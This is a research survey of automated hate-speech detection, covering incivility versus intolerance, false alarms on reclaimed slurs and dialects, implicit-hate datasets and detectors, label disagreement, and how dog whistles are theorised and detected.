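Herrmann and colleagues labelled 2,030 memes for incivility and intolerance. Of every 100 memes, 44 were uncivil, 37 were intolerant, and 31 were both. A filter that detected rudeness perfectly and used it as a stand-in for intolerance would catch 84% of the intolerant memes, and 70% of the memes it flagged would be intolerant.

Suppose people reworded half of the uncivil intolerant memes civilly but kept the message. The filter would catch only 15.5 of every 37 intolerant memes. Recall would fall to 42% and precision to 54%, although the amount of intolerance would be the same.

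A filter that has learned only tone will score well on a test set of mostly rude intolerance, so such a test set can hide this weakness. People who post hostile material have a reason to change their wording once they learn what a filter removes, so the original 84% would probably not last.

The Hateful Memes dataset came with a single label, "hateful", which its creators defined mainly by attacks on protected groups. Herrmann and colleagues found that this label matched their intolerance label for 89% of the memes and their incivility label for 80%. A single label can therefore track content more closely than tone if it is defined by content. However, the "hateful" label covered more than 90% of the memes with racist, sexist or religious intolerance but only 35% of those with political intolerance, such as calls to eliminate political opponents.

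The team then trained two models that read both images and text, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, each with about 7 billion parameters. They trained one version of each on the "hateful" label and another on the separate tone and content labels. The table shows their errors.

| Model | Label it learned and had to detect | Harmful memes missed | Harmless memes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | Hateful | 75% | 1% |
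| LLaVA-1.6 | Intolerant | 52% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Hateful | 58% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Intolerant | 36% | 9% |

The models with separate labels missed far fewer harmful memes. However, the two versions had to detect different things, so comparing the rows does not isolate the effect of the training labels. Herrmann and colleagues describe the rise in false alarms as not substantial, but for LLaVA it would mean about 90 wrongly flagged memes per 1,000 harmless ones instead of 10. That is a major drawback on a platform where nearly everything is harmless.

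A more direct comparison tests both versions of each model on the same task, detecting intolerance. LLaVA was right 75% of the time after training on the separate labels and 71% after training on the "hateful" label. For Qwen, the figures were 76% and 78%. Separate labels alone therefore did not consistently improve detection of intolerance. They did help both models detect incivility, because the "hateful" label contains little information about it.

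Training on all three labels together worked best. Qwen's accuracy rose by about five percentage points on each label and reached 81% for intolerance, matching GPT-5.1, OpenAI's commercial model, which received no special training. LLaVA gained between one and three points. These rates combine civil and rude intolerance, and only about 120 of the memes were both civil and intolerant, so the gains could have come largely from the rude majority. A separate recall figure for the civil group would be needed to tell.

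### Harmless language that sounds hostile

The same reliance on wording causes false alarms for people whose ordinary speech contains words or forms that a classifier associates with abuse. Sap and colleagues documented this for African American English in 2019. Hede and colleagues, who cite that work, note that both human annotators and automatic systems are more likely to label the dialect toxic. A classifier trained on human labels can learn the annotators' bias and repeat it at scale.

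Drag queens' tweets are another example, because they often contain mock insults and reclaimed slurs, which are slurs that members of the insulted group use among themselves to express pride or friendship. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 study of such tweets by Dias Oliva and colleagues as evidence that Perspective flags LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs too often.

These errors can spread from moderation to language models. When developers use Perspective to remove toxic text from training data, they also remove a disproportionate amount of harmless writing by these communities. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the resulting models are worse at understanding the people who write that way. Grading the models with Perspective will not reveal the loss, because the same biased tool filtered their training data.

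Newer systems have not solved the problem. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) audited four general language models and four moderation systems, with Perspective as a baseline. The audit used 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs against Black people, gay men and women. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each post used the slur in a reclaimed or a derogatory way.

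The audit measured agreement with the community's majority view using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Across all three slurs, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. They did worst on the slur against Black people, where nearly every score was negative and the best was 0.04. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt.

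WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use of a slur as harmful. It also flagged nearly every derogatory use, so it seems to have responded to the slur regardless of how it was used. Its developers designed it mainly to judge requests to chatbots, whereas the audit tested it on ordinary posts. The result is a reason not to use it to moderate a social network, but it does not measure how well the model does its intended job.

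The comparison with human judgment was also somewhat unfair to the systems. The community's annotators were told to suppose that the author belonged to the group. The basic prompt in the audit did not give the models this information, and the posts often do not reveal it. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect missing information about the speaker rather than a failure to understand the words. Deployed filters often lack this information too, so their users would still see the errors. The audited models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are also well behind current models.

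Chance and Chang then gave the models definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use, along with the assumption about the author. This improved the results for several systems but worsened them for Llama 3 and WildChat, another general model. After the researchers added a statement that reclaimed language did not violate the policy of ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, its F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Its average estimate of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The system had become more lenient overall, so it would wrongly remove fewer friendly posts but risk missing more real abuse.

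## Implicit hate: datasets and detectors

Implicit hate is speech that disparages a protected group through indirect or coded language. Detectors learn to recognise it from labelled examples, which are hard to collect because a search for hostile words will not find them. Some researchers look for examples in places where hostility is common, and others have language models write them. Both approaches leave patterns in the data that a detector can learn instead of the hateful meaning.

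### Examples from hate groups

*Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) draws on 4.7 million tweets from the accounts of American hate groups between 2015 and 2017. The researchers chose the three most-followed accounts for each of eight ideologies, including white nationalism, Black separatism and hostility to Muslims. They then kept tweets that contained words typical of each ideology but no swear words or slurs.

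Three crowd workers labelled each tweet as explicit hate, implicit hate or not hate, and the majority vote set the label. Trained research assistants then sorted the implicit tweets into six categories. White grievance casts the majority as the real victims of racism, incitement praises hate groups or their ideas, and inferiority language presents a group as lesser or subhuman. The other categories are irony, stereotypes and misinformation, and threats, which include calls to take away a group's rights. The assistants rejected about 15% of the tweets that the crowd had called implicit hate.

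Two annotators also wrote down whom each implicit tweet targets and what it implies. One tweet expresses mock horror that Disney "will be forced into hiring Americans". The researchers read it as a claim that Disney hires only foreigners or only non-white people. That reading depends on knowing that a hate group posted the tweet.

Few tweets fell into the irony, inferiority and threat categories, so the team added more, using a classifier to find likely candidates among the unlabelled tweets and taking other posts from two existing datasets. This may have made the three categories easier to detect, since examples that one classifier can find are often easy for others too. The team's best detector missed 6% of threats, 9% of ironic tweets and 12% of inferiority language, compared with 23% of stereotypes, 30% of white grievance and 36% of incitement.

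### Examples from a language model

*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) is a dataset designed to stop detectors from treating the name of a group as a sign of hate. In SBIC, a dataset of Reddit and Twitter posts, more than 93% of mentions of Jewish people are toxic, so a classifier can score well by flagging every mention. Hartvigsen and colleagues used GPT-3 to produce roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless statements about each of 13 minority groups. They gave the model either hateful or harmless example sentences about one group, and it generated similar ones. Of the 274,186 statements in ToxiGen, 98.2% contain no profanity or slurs.

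Each statement's label reflects what its prompt was meant to produce, which is not always what GPT-3 wrote. When people checked a sample, they confirmed 95% of the harmless labels but only 68% of the hateful ones. Among statements generated to mislead a classifier, they confirmed only 40% of the hateful labels. A detector trained on the full dataset therefore learns from many harmless statements marked as hateful.

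Training on ToxiGen still helped HateBERT, an existing hate detector. Its AUC, the chance that it gives a random hateful text a higher score than a random harmless one, rose from 0.60 to 0.67 on Latent Hatred and from 0.47 to 0.66 on DynaHate, another set of texts written by people. Guessing would score 0.5. On ToxiGen's own statements, the AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.96. This much larger gain suggests that HateBERT also learned how GPT-3 writes. The harmless examples in the prompts came from news articles and blogs and the hateful ones from Reddit and hate forums, so the harmless and hateful statements GPT-3 generated may differ in style as well as meaning.

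The table compares four datasets in the versions that Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025) used for *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*.

| Dataset | Source of the texts | Share labelled hateful | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Hatred | Tweets from American hate groups | 29% | American extremist politics of 2015–2017 |
| SBIC | Reddit and Twitter posts | 54% | Counts offensive posts as hateful; 31% of posts are set-ups for mean jokes |
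| DynaHate | Texts that people wrote to fool a classifier | 54% | Whatever that classifier found difficult |
| ToxiGen | GPT-3 statements that people have checked | 38% | GPT-3's style and a fixed list of groups |

### Detection methods

Most detectors start with an encoder, a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. A small classifier then uses the embedding to estimate the probability of hate. Fine-tuning adjusts both parts using labelled posts. On Latent Hatred, ElSherief and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.70 by fine-tuning BERT, a Google encoder from 2018. Perspective scored 0.55, and a simple classifier that only counted words scored 0.64. The word counter did well for a dataset with hardly any slurs, so ordinary words must help considerably in identifying hate.

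**Implied statements.** Some methods use a language model to try to write out what a post implies, then give a classifier both the post and the implied statement. ElSherief and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write such statements, and its wording overlapped well with what people had written. The researchers intended the statements as explanations for moderators and did not test whether they improved detection.

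*SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) tested how much it helps to give a model the correct implied statement. Its benchmark consists of calm arguments that lead the reader to a hostile conclusion. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, flagged 23% of the most heavily veiled arguments from the text alone and 92% when the prompt also supplied the unstated premise. The premise says outright that the group does harm, so the model no longer had to infer this. The model can evidently recognise stated hostility, but it may not be able to write the premise itself. The test also included no harmless arguments, on which a wrongly supplied premise might cause false alarms.

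Detectors trained on machine-written explanations have done less well. In a comparison by Cheremetiev and colleagues, one of them, HARE, was 70% accurate on DynaHate after training on SBIC, while a plain classifier on top of a modern embedding model reached 69% without any explanations. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) also finds that HARE's performance is limited on some datasets. *Focal Inferential Infusion Coupled with Tractable Density Discrimination for Implicit Hate Detection* (2023) and *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* (2026) instead use implied statements during training to move a post's embedding closer to that of its implied meaning, so the finished detector needs only the post.

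**Codetypes.** In *Cracking the Code*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) give the detector information about six ways writers disguise hate, which they call codetypes: irony, metaphor, pun, idiom, abbreviation and argot (a community's private vocabulary). These were the most common devices in a sample of 200 Chinese posts. The better of their two methods is much like an activation probe. The language model reads the post together with the codetypes' names, definitions or examples, and a simple classifier labels the post using the activations at every layer.

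At best, the added information raised F1 from 0.63 to 0.70 on Latent Hatred, from 0.66 to 0.73 on ISHate, another English dataset, and from 0.77 to 0.81 on ToxiCN, a set of Chinese forum posts. The team tried 21 ways of adding it, and the benefit depended heavily on the model. On Latent Hatred, 15 of the 21 improved a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, but only 2 improved Baichuan2. Simply asking the models whether a post was hateful worked badly. F1 on Latent Hatred never exceeded 0.43, even when the prompt described the codetypes. Wei and colleagues count 7,100 implicit tweets in Latent Hatred, while Cheremetiev and colleagues count 5,460, so their scores are not directly comparable.

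*AmpleHate* (Lee, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) builds on how people read implicitly hateful posts. A reader first works out which group a post is about and then how the rest of the sentence relates to that group. Similarly, AmpleHate uses attention, the mechanism a language model uses to weigh words against one another, to strengthen the link between the target and its context. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* finds that this works better than relying on a sentence embedding alone. The approach may work less well when a post never names its target. Su and colleagues found that the average detector caught 44% of their arguments when the text named the group and 33% when it referred to the group indirectly.

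**Specialized embeddings.** Cheremetiev and colleagues fine-tuned newer encoders, most of them built from large language models and all trained on far more text than BERT. On Latent Hatred, their best model reached a macro-F1 of 81.7, slightly above the previous best method's 80.6. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for hateful posts and the F1 for harmless ones, here on a scale from 0 to 100. They also gave a BERT-based detector background information that Llama 2 had written about each tweet, but this raised its score only from 77.1 to 77.3.

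**Community agents.** *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak, 2026) uses several copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. One copy, the moderator, receives the post and the name of the targeted group, gives a first verdict and decides whether it needs advice. If it does, the system retrieves Wikipedia material about the group and uses it to instruct a second copy, the community agent. The moderator then considers the agent's opinion and makes a final decision.

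The team tested this on 600 ToxiGen statements, 100 about each of six groups. The system caught 75% of the hateful statements on average and wrongly flagged 3% of the harmless ones. When the same model reasoned step by step without an adviser, it caught 59% and wrongly flagged 4.5%. The system's gain was large but did not extend to every group. For statements about Black people, the system caught 80% and step-by-step reasoning caught 82%. The agents also represent communities only as Wikipedia describes them. The system judged one sentence harmless because the sentence only asked why women were still fighting for a right to vote that they already have. Recognising the remark as dismissive requires knowing something about what women still campaign for.

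### Transfer between datasets

A detector that has learned to recognize implicit hate should also work on datasets it wasn't trained on. Cheremetiev and colleagues tested this by training models on Latent Hatred and running them on the other three datasets. The table shows the macro-F1 scores, where random guessing would score about 50 on a balanced dataset.

| Model trained on Latent Hatred | Latent Hatred | SBIC | DynaHate | ToxiGen |
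|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAHN, an earlier detector built on the RoBERTa encoder | 81 | 64 | 50 | 64 |
| Qwen3-8B, a general language model | 77 | 64 | 57 | 71 |
| Jasper, an embedding model with 2 billion parameters | 82 | 74 | 64 | 81 |
| NV-Embed, an embedding model with 7 billion parameters | 81 | 77 | 73 | 85 |

LAHN and NV-Embed perform equally well on Latent Hatred, but LAHN does no better than guessing on DynaHate. *Learn from Failure* (2025) attributes such failures to shortcuts, which ordinary training rewards when they work on the training data.

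Scores can also drop because the datasets define hate differently. SBIC counts posts that are merely offensive, while this version of Latent Hatred leaves out explicit hate altogether. But these differences applied to both models, and LAHN scored 16 points lower on ToxiGen than on Latent Hatred, while NV-Embed scored 4 points higher. Most of LAHN's drop must therefore come from what it had learned. NV-Embed could have had an unfair advantage if its original training text included the test datasets. Cheremetiev and colleagues checked the embedding models' documentation for this and found no mention of the test datasets.

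Transfer from SBIC to Latent Hatred is harder than the reverse. A simple classifier on top of NV-Embed's unmodified embeddings scored 86 on SBIC but only 64 on Latent Hatred when trained on SBIC. When trained on Latent Hatred, it scored 80 there and 73 on SBIC. According to ElSherief and colleagues, 28.5% of SBIC's hateful posts contain expletives, compared with 3.2% in Latent Hatred. A detector can therefore do well on SBIC partly by recognising rude words, which helps little on Latent Hatred.

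### How current systems score

Su and colleagues provide the most direct test of moderation systems on hate that sounds reasonable. They used a language model to write three calmer versions of each of 4,745 hateful posts, all supporting the same conclusion. The table shows the percentage that each kind of system flagged, and the last row shows the percentage in which at least two of three trained annotators could find a hostile position.

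| | Original post | Calm argument | Group named indirectly | Hostility also veiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older hate detectors (average of 3) | 57 | 17 | 11 | 7 |
| Guard models (average of 3) | 70 | 35 | 38 | 18 |
| Small open language models (average of 4) | 91 | 65 | 45 | 27 |
| GPT-5-mini | 92 | 70 | 49 | 50 |
| Human annotators | – | 85 | 76 | 64 |

General language models did better than systems built for moderation, but every group of systems did much worse once the posts sounded reasonable. The decline across the calm versions is harder to interpret. From the first to the last, the average system's detection rate fell by 22 points, but the share of texts that people recognised as hostile also fell by 21 points. Systems may have flagged fewer of the veiled texts because fewer were recognisably hateful. The gap between people and the average system, which stayed about the same throughout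 at more than 40 points, is better evidence of a weakness in the systems.

Two features of the test limit what we can conclude from the percentages. A safety filter rejected unsuitable texts during generation, so the remaining ones were likely to be difficult for similar filters. The benchmark also contains no harmless texts, so a system that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, September 2026) repeats an earlier test of moderation services on 7,838 texts that language models had written about various identity groups. It reports F1 scores, which reflect false alarms as well as missed hate. TweetHate, the best specialised detector, and OpenAI's latest moderation service both scored 0.84, and Perspective scored 0.82. On posts written by people, TweetHate scored 0.66, OpenAI's service 0.52 and Perspective 0.48. The texts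 include open as well as implicit hate, so the scores would probably be lower for implicit hate alone.

Becker and colleagues also report that detectors did worse on text from newer models. OpenAI's service scored 0.94 on text from GPT-3.5 and 0.66 on text from GPT-4. But 72% of the GPT-3.5 texts in the original benchmark were hateful, compared with 30% of the GPT-4 texts. A filter that flagged everything would score 0.84 on the first set and 0.46 on the second, so the difference in the share of hateful texts could explain much of the drop. That share may also affect the comparison with human posts.

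The team also had GPT-5-mini label the texts. Measured against the human labels, it caught 92% of the hateful texts, and 82% of the texts it flagged were hateful. Its F1 of 0.87 was slightly higher than that of any specialised detector. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash are both 2025 models built for speed and low cost, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better than these results suggest.

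### False alarms on harmless mentions of groups

Detectors of implicit hate can mistake the name of a group for hostility, just as toxicity classifiers do. ElSherief and colleagues found that their classifier flagged too many tweets with words such as "Jew" and "Black", and that it associated all discussion of diversity with white grievance. Newer embeddings still have this problem. NV-Embed tended to flag harmless tweets about immigration or Jewish people and to miss hateful ones about the American far right. Overall, it caught 80% of the hateful tweets in Latent Hatred and flagged 14% of the harmless ones. On a platform where 1% of posts are hateful, those rates would mean about 18 false alarms for every hateful post caught. The real ratio might be lower, because ordinary posts are probably easier to recognize as harmless than harmless tweets from hate groups.

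Cheremetiev and colleagues also changed the subject of one insulting sentence. NV-Embed gave it a 69% probability of hate when it was about Jews, 53% when it was about white people and 41% when it was about an unspecified "they". Some difference is reasonable, because an insult to nobody in particular is not hate speech. A difference between two named groups is harder to justify when the claim is the same.

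*When to Invoke* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy for such differences. The system substitutes several groups into the same sentence and compares the scores. If they vary too much, it prompts the language model to judge the sentence again without regard to the group. In one example, scores of 0.88, 0.69 and 0.82 became 0.72, 0.71 and 0.73. But the second prompt requires scores within 0.02 of each other, so they would converge even if the new judgment were wrong. Equal scores are also the wrong goal when a stereotype exists for only one of the groups, because the sentence may then be hateful about that group and merely odd about the others.

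More information about hate can cause more false alarms. Wei and colleagues found that models given longer descriptions of the codetypes were more likely to mistake neutral statements about sensitive groups for implicit hate. Becker and colleagues report that Perspective flagged 595 texts about gay people, of which only 87 were hateful. One of the harmless texts called gay people "awesome". The original study's results did not show this problem, and the team suspects that choosing thresholds to get the highest F1 caused it. The 595 flagged texts are more than the 486 the team generated for each group, so they may include posts from another dataset.

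### Disagreement over the labels

All these scores measure agreement with the dataset's labels, but annotators often disagree about implicit hate. All three crowd workers agreed on only 45.6% of the tweets in Latent Hatred. For the ToxiGen statements that people checked, the figure was 55%. Cheremetiev and colleagues examined their detectors' most confident mistakes and found tweets labeled "not hate" that they considered obviously hateful, so the detectors may have been right about those tweets.

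Missing context causes some of the disagreement. A crowd worker who does not know that a hate group posted the Disney tweet could reasonably read it as an ordinary complaint about outsourcing. Some detector errors have the same cause. NV-Embed missed a tweet about the "alt-right" being proved right about nationalism. A reader has to know what the alt-right is to recognize that tweet as hate.

People also disagree about where offensive opinion ends and hate begins. Latent Hatred gives a "hate" label to a tweet that calls for deporting people "as the law requires". Readers could see this as an attack on immigrants or as a harsh opinion about enforcing the law. SBIC avoids this question by asking whether a post is offensive, but people can find a political opinion offensive without considering it hateful. In SoftHateBench, detectors did worst on posts about politics and social class, where hostile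 arguments often look like ordinary policy proposals.

Labeling with a language model does not settle these disputes. GPT-5-mini disagreed with the human labels on 13.6% of the HateBench texts. It called 748 harmless texts hateful and 270 hateful texts harmless, so a benchmark with its labels would favor detectors that flag too much. When Becker and colleagues labeled their new texts with GPT-5-mini, OpenAI's own moderation service came first on every measure. They suspect this was partly because the labeler and the service both use OpenAI models.

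Some of the measured error may therefore be real disagreement. The figures for Latent Hatred support this. At least two of the three crowd workers agreed on 95.3% of the tweets, and all three agreed on 45.6%, so a worker's label matched the majority label about 83% of the time. The best detector in the tests by Cheremetiev and colleagues matched the dataset's labels 85% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the workers chose among three labels and the detector between two, and each worker's vote counted towards the majority. Even so, a detector that agrees with the majority about as often as a typical rater does may have little left to learn from this dataset. A further gain of one or two points could just mean that it has learned these raters' habits.

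The main reply is that people largely agree on some implicit hate that detectors miss. Su and colleagues mixed calm hateful arguments with calm arguments in favour of the same groups. The majority view of three trained annotators matched the intended label 86% of the time, so most of the hostility was clear to people, but the average system caught only 44% of the plainest calm hateful arguments. Disagreement among raters also cannot explain why a detector's score changes when only the group's name is changed, or why LAHN fails on datasets where NV-Embed succeeds.

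Some disagreement also comes from a lack of knowledge and disappears with training. When ElSherief and colleagues asked crowd workers to sort tweets into the six categories, the workers agreed less than 30% of the time. Research assistants reached moderate agreement, with a kappa of about 0.6, after several training sessions. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to distrust small gains on Latent Hatred, though it poorly explains the large gap on SoftHateBench. If dataset builders published every rater's vote, researchers could distinguish detector errors from rater disagreement by scoring detectors separately on the texts where trained raters agree.

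## Dog whistles and coded words

Some hateful posts depend on a single dog whistle, an expression that most readers take at face value but that has a second meaning for a particular group. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "cosmopolitan", which means "worldly" to most people but "Jewish" to some antisemites. A platform that blocked a list of dog whistles would also block people who use the same words in the ordinary way.

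### Overt and covert dog whistles

*Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language* (Saul, 2018) classifies dog whistles by whether the target audience notices their second meaning and whether the speaker intends it.

An overt dog whistle is a message that its target audience recognises and other people miss. In his 2003 State of the Union address, George W. Bush spoke of the "wonder-working power" in the goodness and faith of the American people. Most listeners heard ordinary political praise, but fundamentalist Christians knew the phrase as a reference to the power of Christ and could conclude that Bush was one of them. This message was not hateful, so a system that detects dog whistles does not necessarily detect hate.

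A covert dog whistle influences people who do not notice it. Saul's main example is an advertisement from George H. W. Bush's 1988 presidential campaign. The advertisement attacked his opponent, Michael Dukakis, over a program that gave prisoners temporary leave. Willie Horton, a Black man convicted of murder, had raped a woman and stabbed a man while on leave. The advertisement showed Horton's photograph but never mentioned race.

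The political scientist Tali Mendelberg, whose research Saul draws on, found that greater exposure to the advertisement made racially resentful voters more likely to favour Bush. This link began to weaken after the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson called the advertisement racist. Mendelberg argues that most white Americans did not want to be racist, so they stopped relying on their racial attitudes once they suspected a racial appeal. In a 2024 article for Oxford University Press, Saul calls this a "covert effect dogwhistle" and suggests that the "Breaking Point" billboard from the Brexit campaign worked in a similar way.

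An experiment by Hurwitz and Peffley (2005) provides clearer evidence than an election can, because many things influence voters during an election. They asked people whether the government should spend money on prisons for violent criminals or on antipoverty programmes. They asked a random half of the participants about "violent inner city criminals" instead. Participants' racial attitudes predicted their answers only when the question included "inner city". The added words made people with negative views of Black Americans more likely to choose prisons and people with liberal views on race less likely to.

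Speakers can also use a dog whistle unintentionally. Reporters replayed the Horton advertisement in stories about crime and negative campaigning. Many had no racial aim, but the replays greatly increased the advertisement's audience. Saul calls these repetitions amplifier dog whistles and does not hold the reporters responsible for the original message. A moderator who judges posts by intent would leave such repetitions up, while one who judges by effect might remove them.

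Covert dog whistles are especially hard to collect as training data. Annotators can label an overt dog whistle after learning the code, but the people influenced by a covert one cannot report its effect, so researchers can detect it only by comparing groups.

### Inference and social signals

Khoo (2017), in *Code words in political discourse*, argues that phrases such as "inner city" have no hidden meaning. Hearers supply the racial content themselves, as in this example:

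1. Statement: a food stamp programme will mainly help inner-city families.
2. Existing belief: most inner-city families are poor and Black.
3. Inference: the programme will mainly help poor Black families.

A listener can then oppose the programme because of race while telling others, or even themselves, that the problem is its cost. This can happen even if the politician didn't intend it or know about the stereotype.

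Khoo supports this view with a test for contradiction. "John stopped smoking, and he never smoked" contradicts itself because "stopped" implies that he used to smoke. "Food stamps help many inner-city families, most of whom are white" may be false, but it does not contradict itself. Khoo concludes that race is not part of what "inner city" means.

One difficulty is that a plain description of the same places, such as "densely populated, high-crime urban areas", should then have the same effect. Khoo replies that people can believe different things about a place depending on how they think of it. This is plausible, but it means the choice of words matters after all, and the theory gives no way to tell which words will bring the stereotype to mind.

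In *Signaling without Saying*, the linguists Robert Henderson and Elin McCready argue that the choice of words in a dog whistle mainly conveys social meaning, which is information about what kind of person is speaking. A regional accent does this too, but everyone can hear an accent. As Mendelsohn and colleagues summarise the account, members of the in-group recognise the speaker's identity from the phrase and use it to work out the message, while outsiders hear only the literal statement. Some dog whistles, such as "wonder-working power", mainly identify the speaker, while others, such as "cosmopolitan", also change what the sentence conveys.

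The two theories have much in common. McCready (2020), in *Dogwhistles. Ideology and trust*, also concludes that the second meaning is not part of an expression's conventional content, because a speaker can coherently deny having said it. Someone who describes a person as "on welfare" can answer an accusation by saying that they have nothing against social programmes. Khoo accepts that hearers may draw on beliefs about who uses a phrase. *Dog Whistles, Covertly Coded Speech, and the Practices that Enable Them* describes Henderson and McCready's theory as adding social meaning to Khoo's.

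Each theory seems to fit different cases. Khoo's explanation is more natural for "inner city", which changed the answers to a survey question where participants had little reason to wonder about the speaker's identity. "Wonder-working power" makes little sense as a dog whistle unless we consider who is speaking. A filter could learn the stereotypes behind terms like "inner city" from ordinary text. To catch phrases like "wonder-working power", it may need to know who is writing and for whom, which a single post often does not reveal.

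### Knowing what a term means

A system that knows a term's hidden meaning may still be unable to tell whether a particular post uses the term in that sense, or to find coded terms that nobody has listed. Researchers have tested these three abilities separately.

Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of 340 English dog whistles, mostly American, from research, news coverage and community wikis. Each entry gives the hidden meaning, the group that uses the term and a real example. The largest categories are racist, antisemitic and transphobic terms, with more than 70 entries each.

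The team asked GPT-3 what the terms meant, using 12 versions of the prompt. Some versions defined "dog whistle", and some asked what the term "secretly" means. With neither hint, only 8.5% of the answers gave the hidden meaning. The word "secretly" raised this to 29.6%, the definition to 43.7%, and both together to 54.3%. For 80.3% of the terms, at least one version of the prompt produced the hidden meaning.

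GPT-3 had therefore learned many meanings that it mentioned only when the prompt hinted at them. This matters for moderation because a filter is not told in advance which words might be coded. The experiment also included no ordinary words, so it did not measure how often the same hints would make the model invent a hidden meaning.

GPT-3 did better on terms from formal politics (56.0% of answers correct) than on online slang (29.4%). When the team asked it to list dog whistles, it produced 69.4% of the formal terms in the glossary but only 12.9% of the online ones. The researchers suggest that the model may have memorised articles exposing particular terms and, if so, it would identify a code best after outsiders had already discovered it.

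The team also tested how coded terms affect toxicity scores. They took 237 hateful sentences with a gap for a group's name and filled the gap with a standard name, a slur or a dog whistle. Perspective API scored the resulting 7,665 sentences. On average, the versions with dog whistles scored lower for toxicity, severe toxicity and identity attack than those with standard names or slurs. This was true of racist, antisemitic and transphobic terms.

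Sentences with slurs also scored lower on average than those with standard names, possibly because Perspective did not recognise some slurs as referring to a group. The lower scores for dog whistles may partly reflect what readers perceive accurately, since many readers would not understand the code either. The sentences were also hateful whichever term was used, so the results show how a coded term changes a score, but not how often coded posts escape moderation in practice.

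### Deciding which meaning a post uses

For the second ability, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, searched Reddit comments and speeches in the US Congress for the terms in the glossary. This produced about 7 million matches, but a match does not show which meaning the writer intended. "Soy", for example, usually refers to a bean, but some people use it to mock liberal men as effeminate.

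The researchers first gave crowd workers and language models 100 sentences, half of which contained a dog whistle. The models had a few examples in their prompts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Crowd workers | GPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether the sentence contains a dog whistle | 66.8 | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| Identify it | 49.0 | 71.1 | 75.5 |
| Give its hidden meaning | 47.3 | 67.0 | 73.5 |

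The first row makes the task look easier than it is. A quarter of the sentences contained no glossary term, so a system could get those right without separating coded uses from innocent ones. The models also sometimes correctly flagged a sentence as hostile but identified the wrong words as the dog whistle.

The team then made the task easier by giving GPT-4 a term, its hidden meaning and about ten sentences containing the term, and asking it to pick out the coded uses. They ran each request three times and kept only the labels that were the same all three times.

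This method produced the Silent Signals dataset from 100,000 of the matches. The dataset has 16,550 examples of 298 terms. The researchers checked 400 examples by hand and found that 85.3% used the term with its glossary meaning. About another 4% used it with a different coded meaning. For example, the glossary lists "terrorist" as a coded attack on Muslims, but some Reddit users applied it to liberals. In most of the remaining errors, the writer used the hidden meaning without intending to attack the group, sometimes to criticise the idea behind it.

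### Finding new terms

Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024) tested the third ability in *Making FETCH! Happen*. They gave each system a large set of posts and 20% of the known dog whistles in it, and the system had to find the rest. The posts came from Twitter, Gab (a social network popular with the far right) and the Reddit part of Silent Signals, where every post contains a dog whistle.

Older methods find new dog whistles by looking for words that appear in similar contexts to known ones. The EarShot system compares whole posts instead. It turns each post into an embedding and finds the posts closest to those containing known dog whistles. One version then asks a language model to list any dog whistles in these posts. Another keeps only the posts that a classifier or language model flags as suspicious and extracts their keywords.

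The table shows the best result for each approach, based on a score that favours precision. Precision is the share of suggested terms that are in the glossary, and recall is the share of the hidden terms that the system found.

| Source | Older methods: precision | Older methods: recall | EarShot: precision | EarShot: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 5.5% | 8.4% | 20.3% | 56.3% |
| Gab | 1.6% | 4.1% | 14.8% | 1.7% |
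| Twitter | 3.0% | 1.5% | 10.0% | 1.5% |

EarShot worked reasonably well only when every post contained a dog whistle. In a test on tweets, another version found 60.3% of the hidden terms, but its precision was 0.94%, so a reviewer would have to reject about 105 suggestions for each correct one. Even this test was easier than searching Twitter itself, because the researchers had made sure one tweet in seven contained a listed term.

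The precision figures may be somewhat too low, since a real dog whistle missing from the glossary counted as an error. The recall figures may be too high as a measure of discovery, because the "new" terms were already in a public glossary that the language models could have seen during training. The systems missed every emoji and often missed recent terms and ambiguous ones such as "Federal Reserve".

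### Tests since 2025

The scores from these three studies are for models from 2024 or earlier. *IYKYK* (De Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) tested somewhat newer models on the private vocabulary of two extremist forums, the misogynist Incels and the white supremacist Stormfront. Its dataset contains 19.4 million posts. For each forum, an expert judged whether 3,050 candidate words were in-group language, meaning words that would suggest the writer belonged to the community. Many such words are not hateful, since members also use them to discuss everyday subjects.

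The best model, Llama 3.3, identified in-group words with an F1 of 80.0% for Incels and 64.4% for Stormfront. A high score was easier to reach for Incels because in-group words made up 46% of the candidates, compared with 13% for Stormfront. Labelling every word as in-group would have scored about 63% for Incels and 23% for Stormfront. Many Incels words also share a few recognisable parts, such as the ending "-cel". Without these words, the best score for Incels fell to 71.0%.

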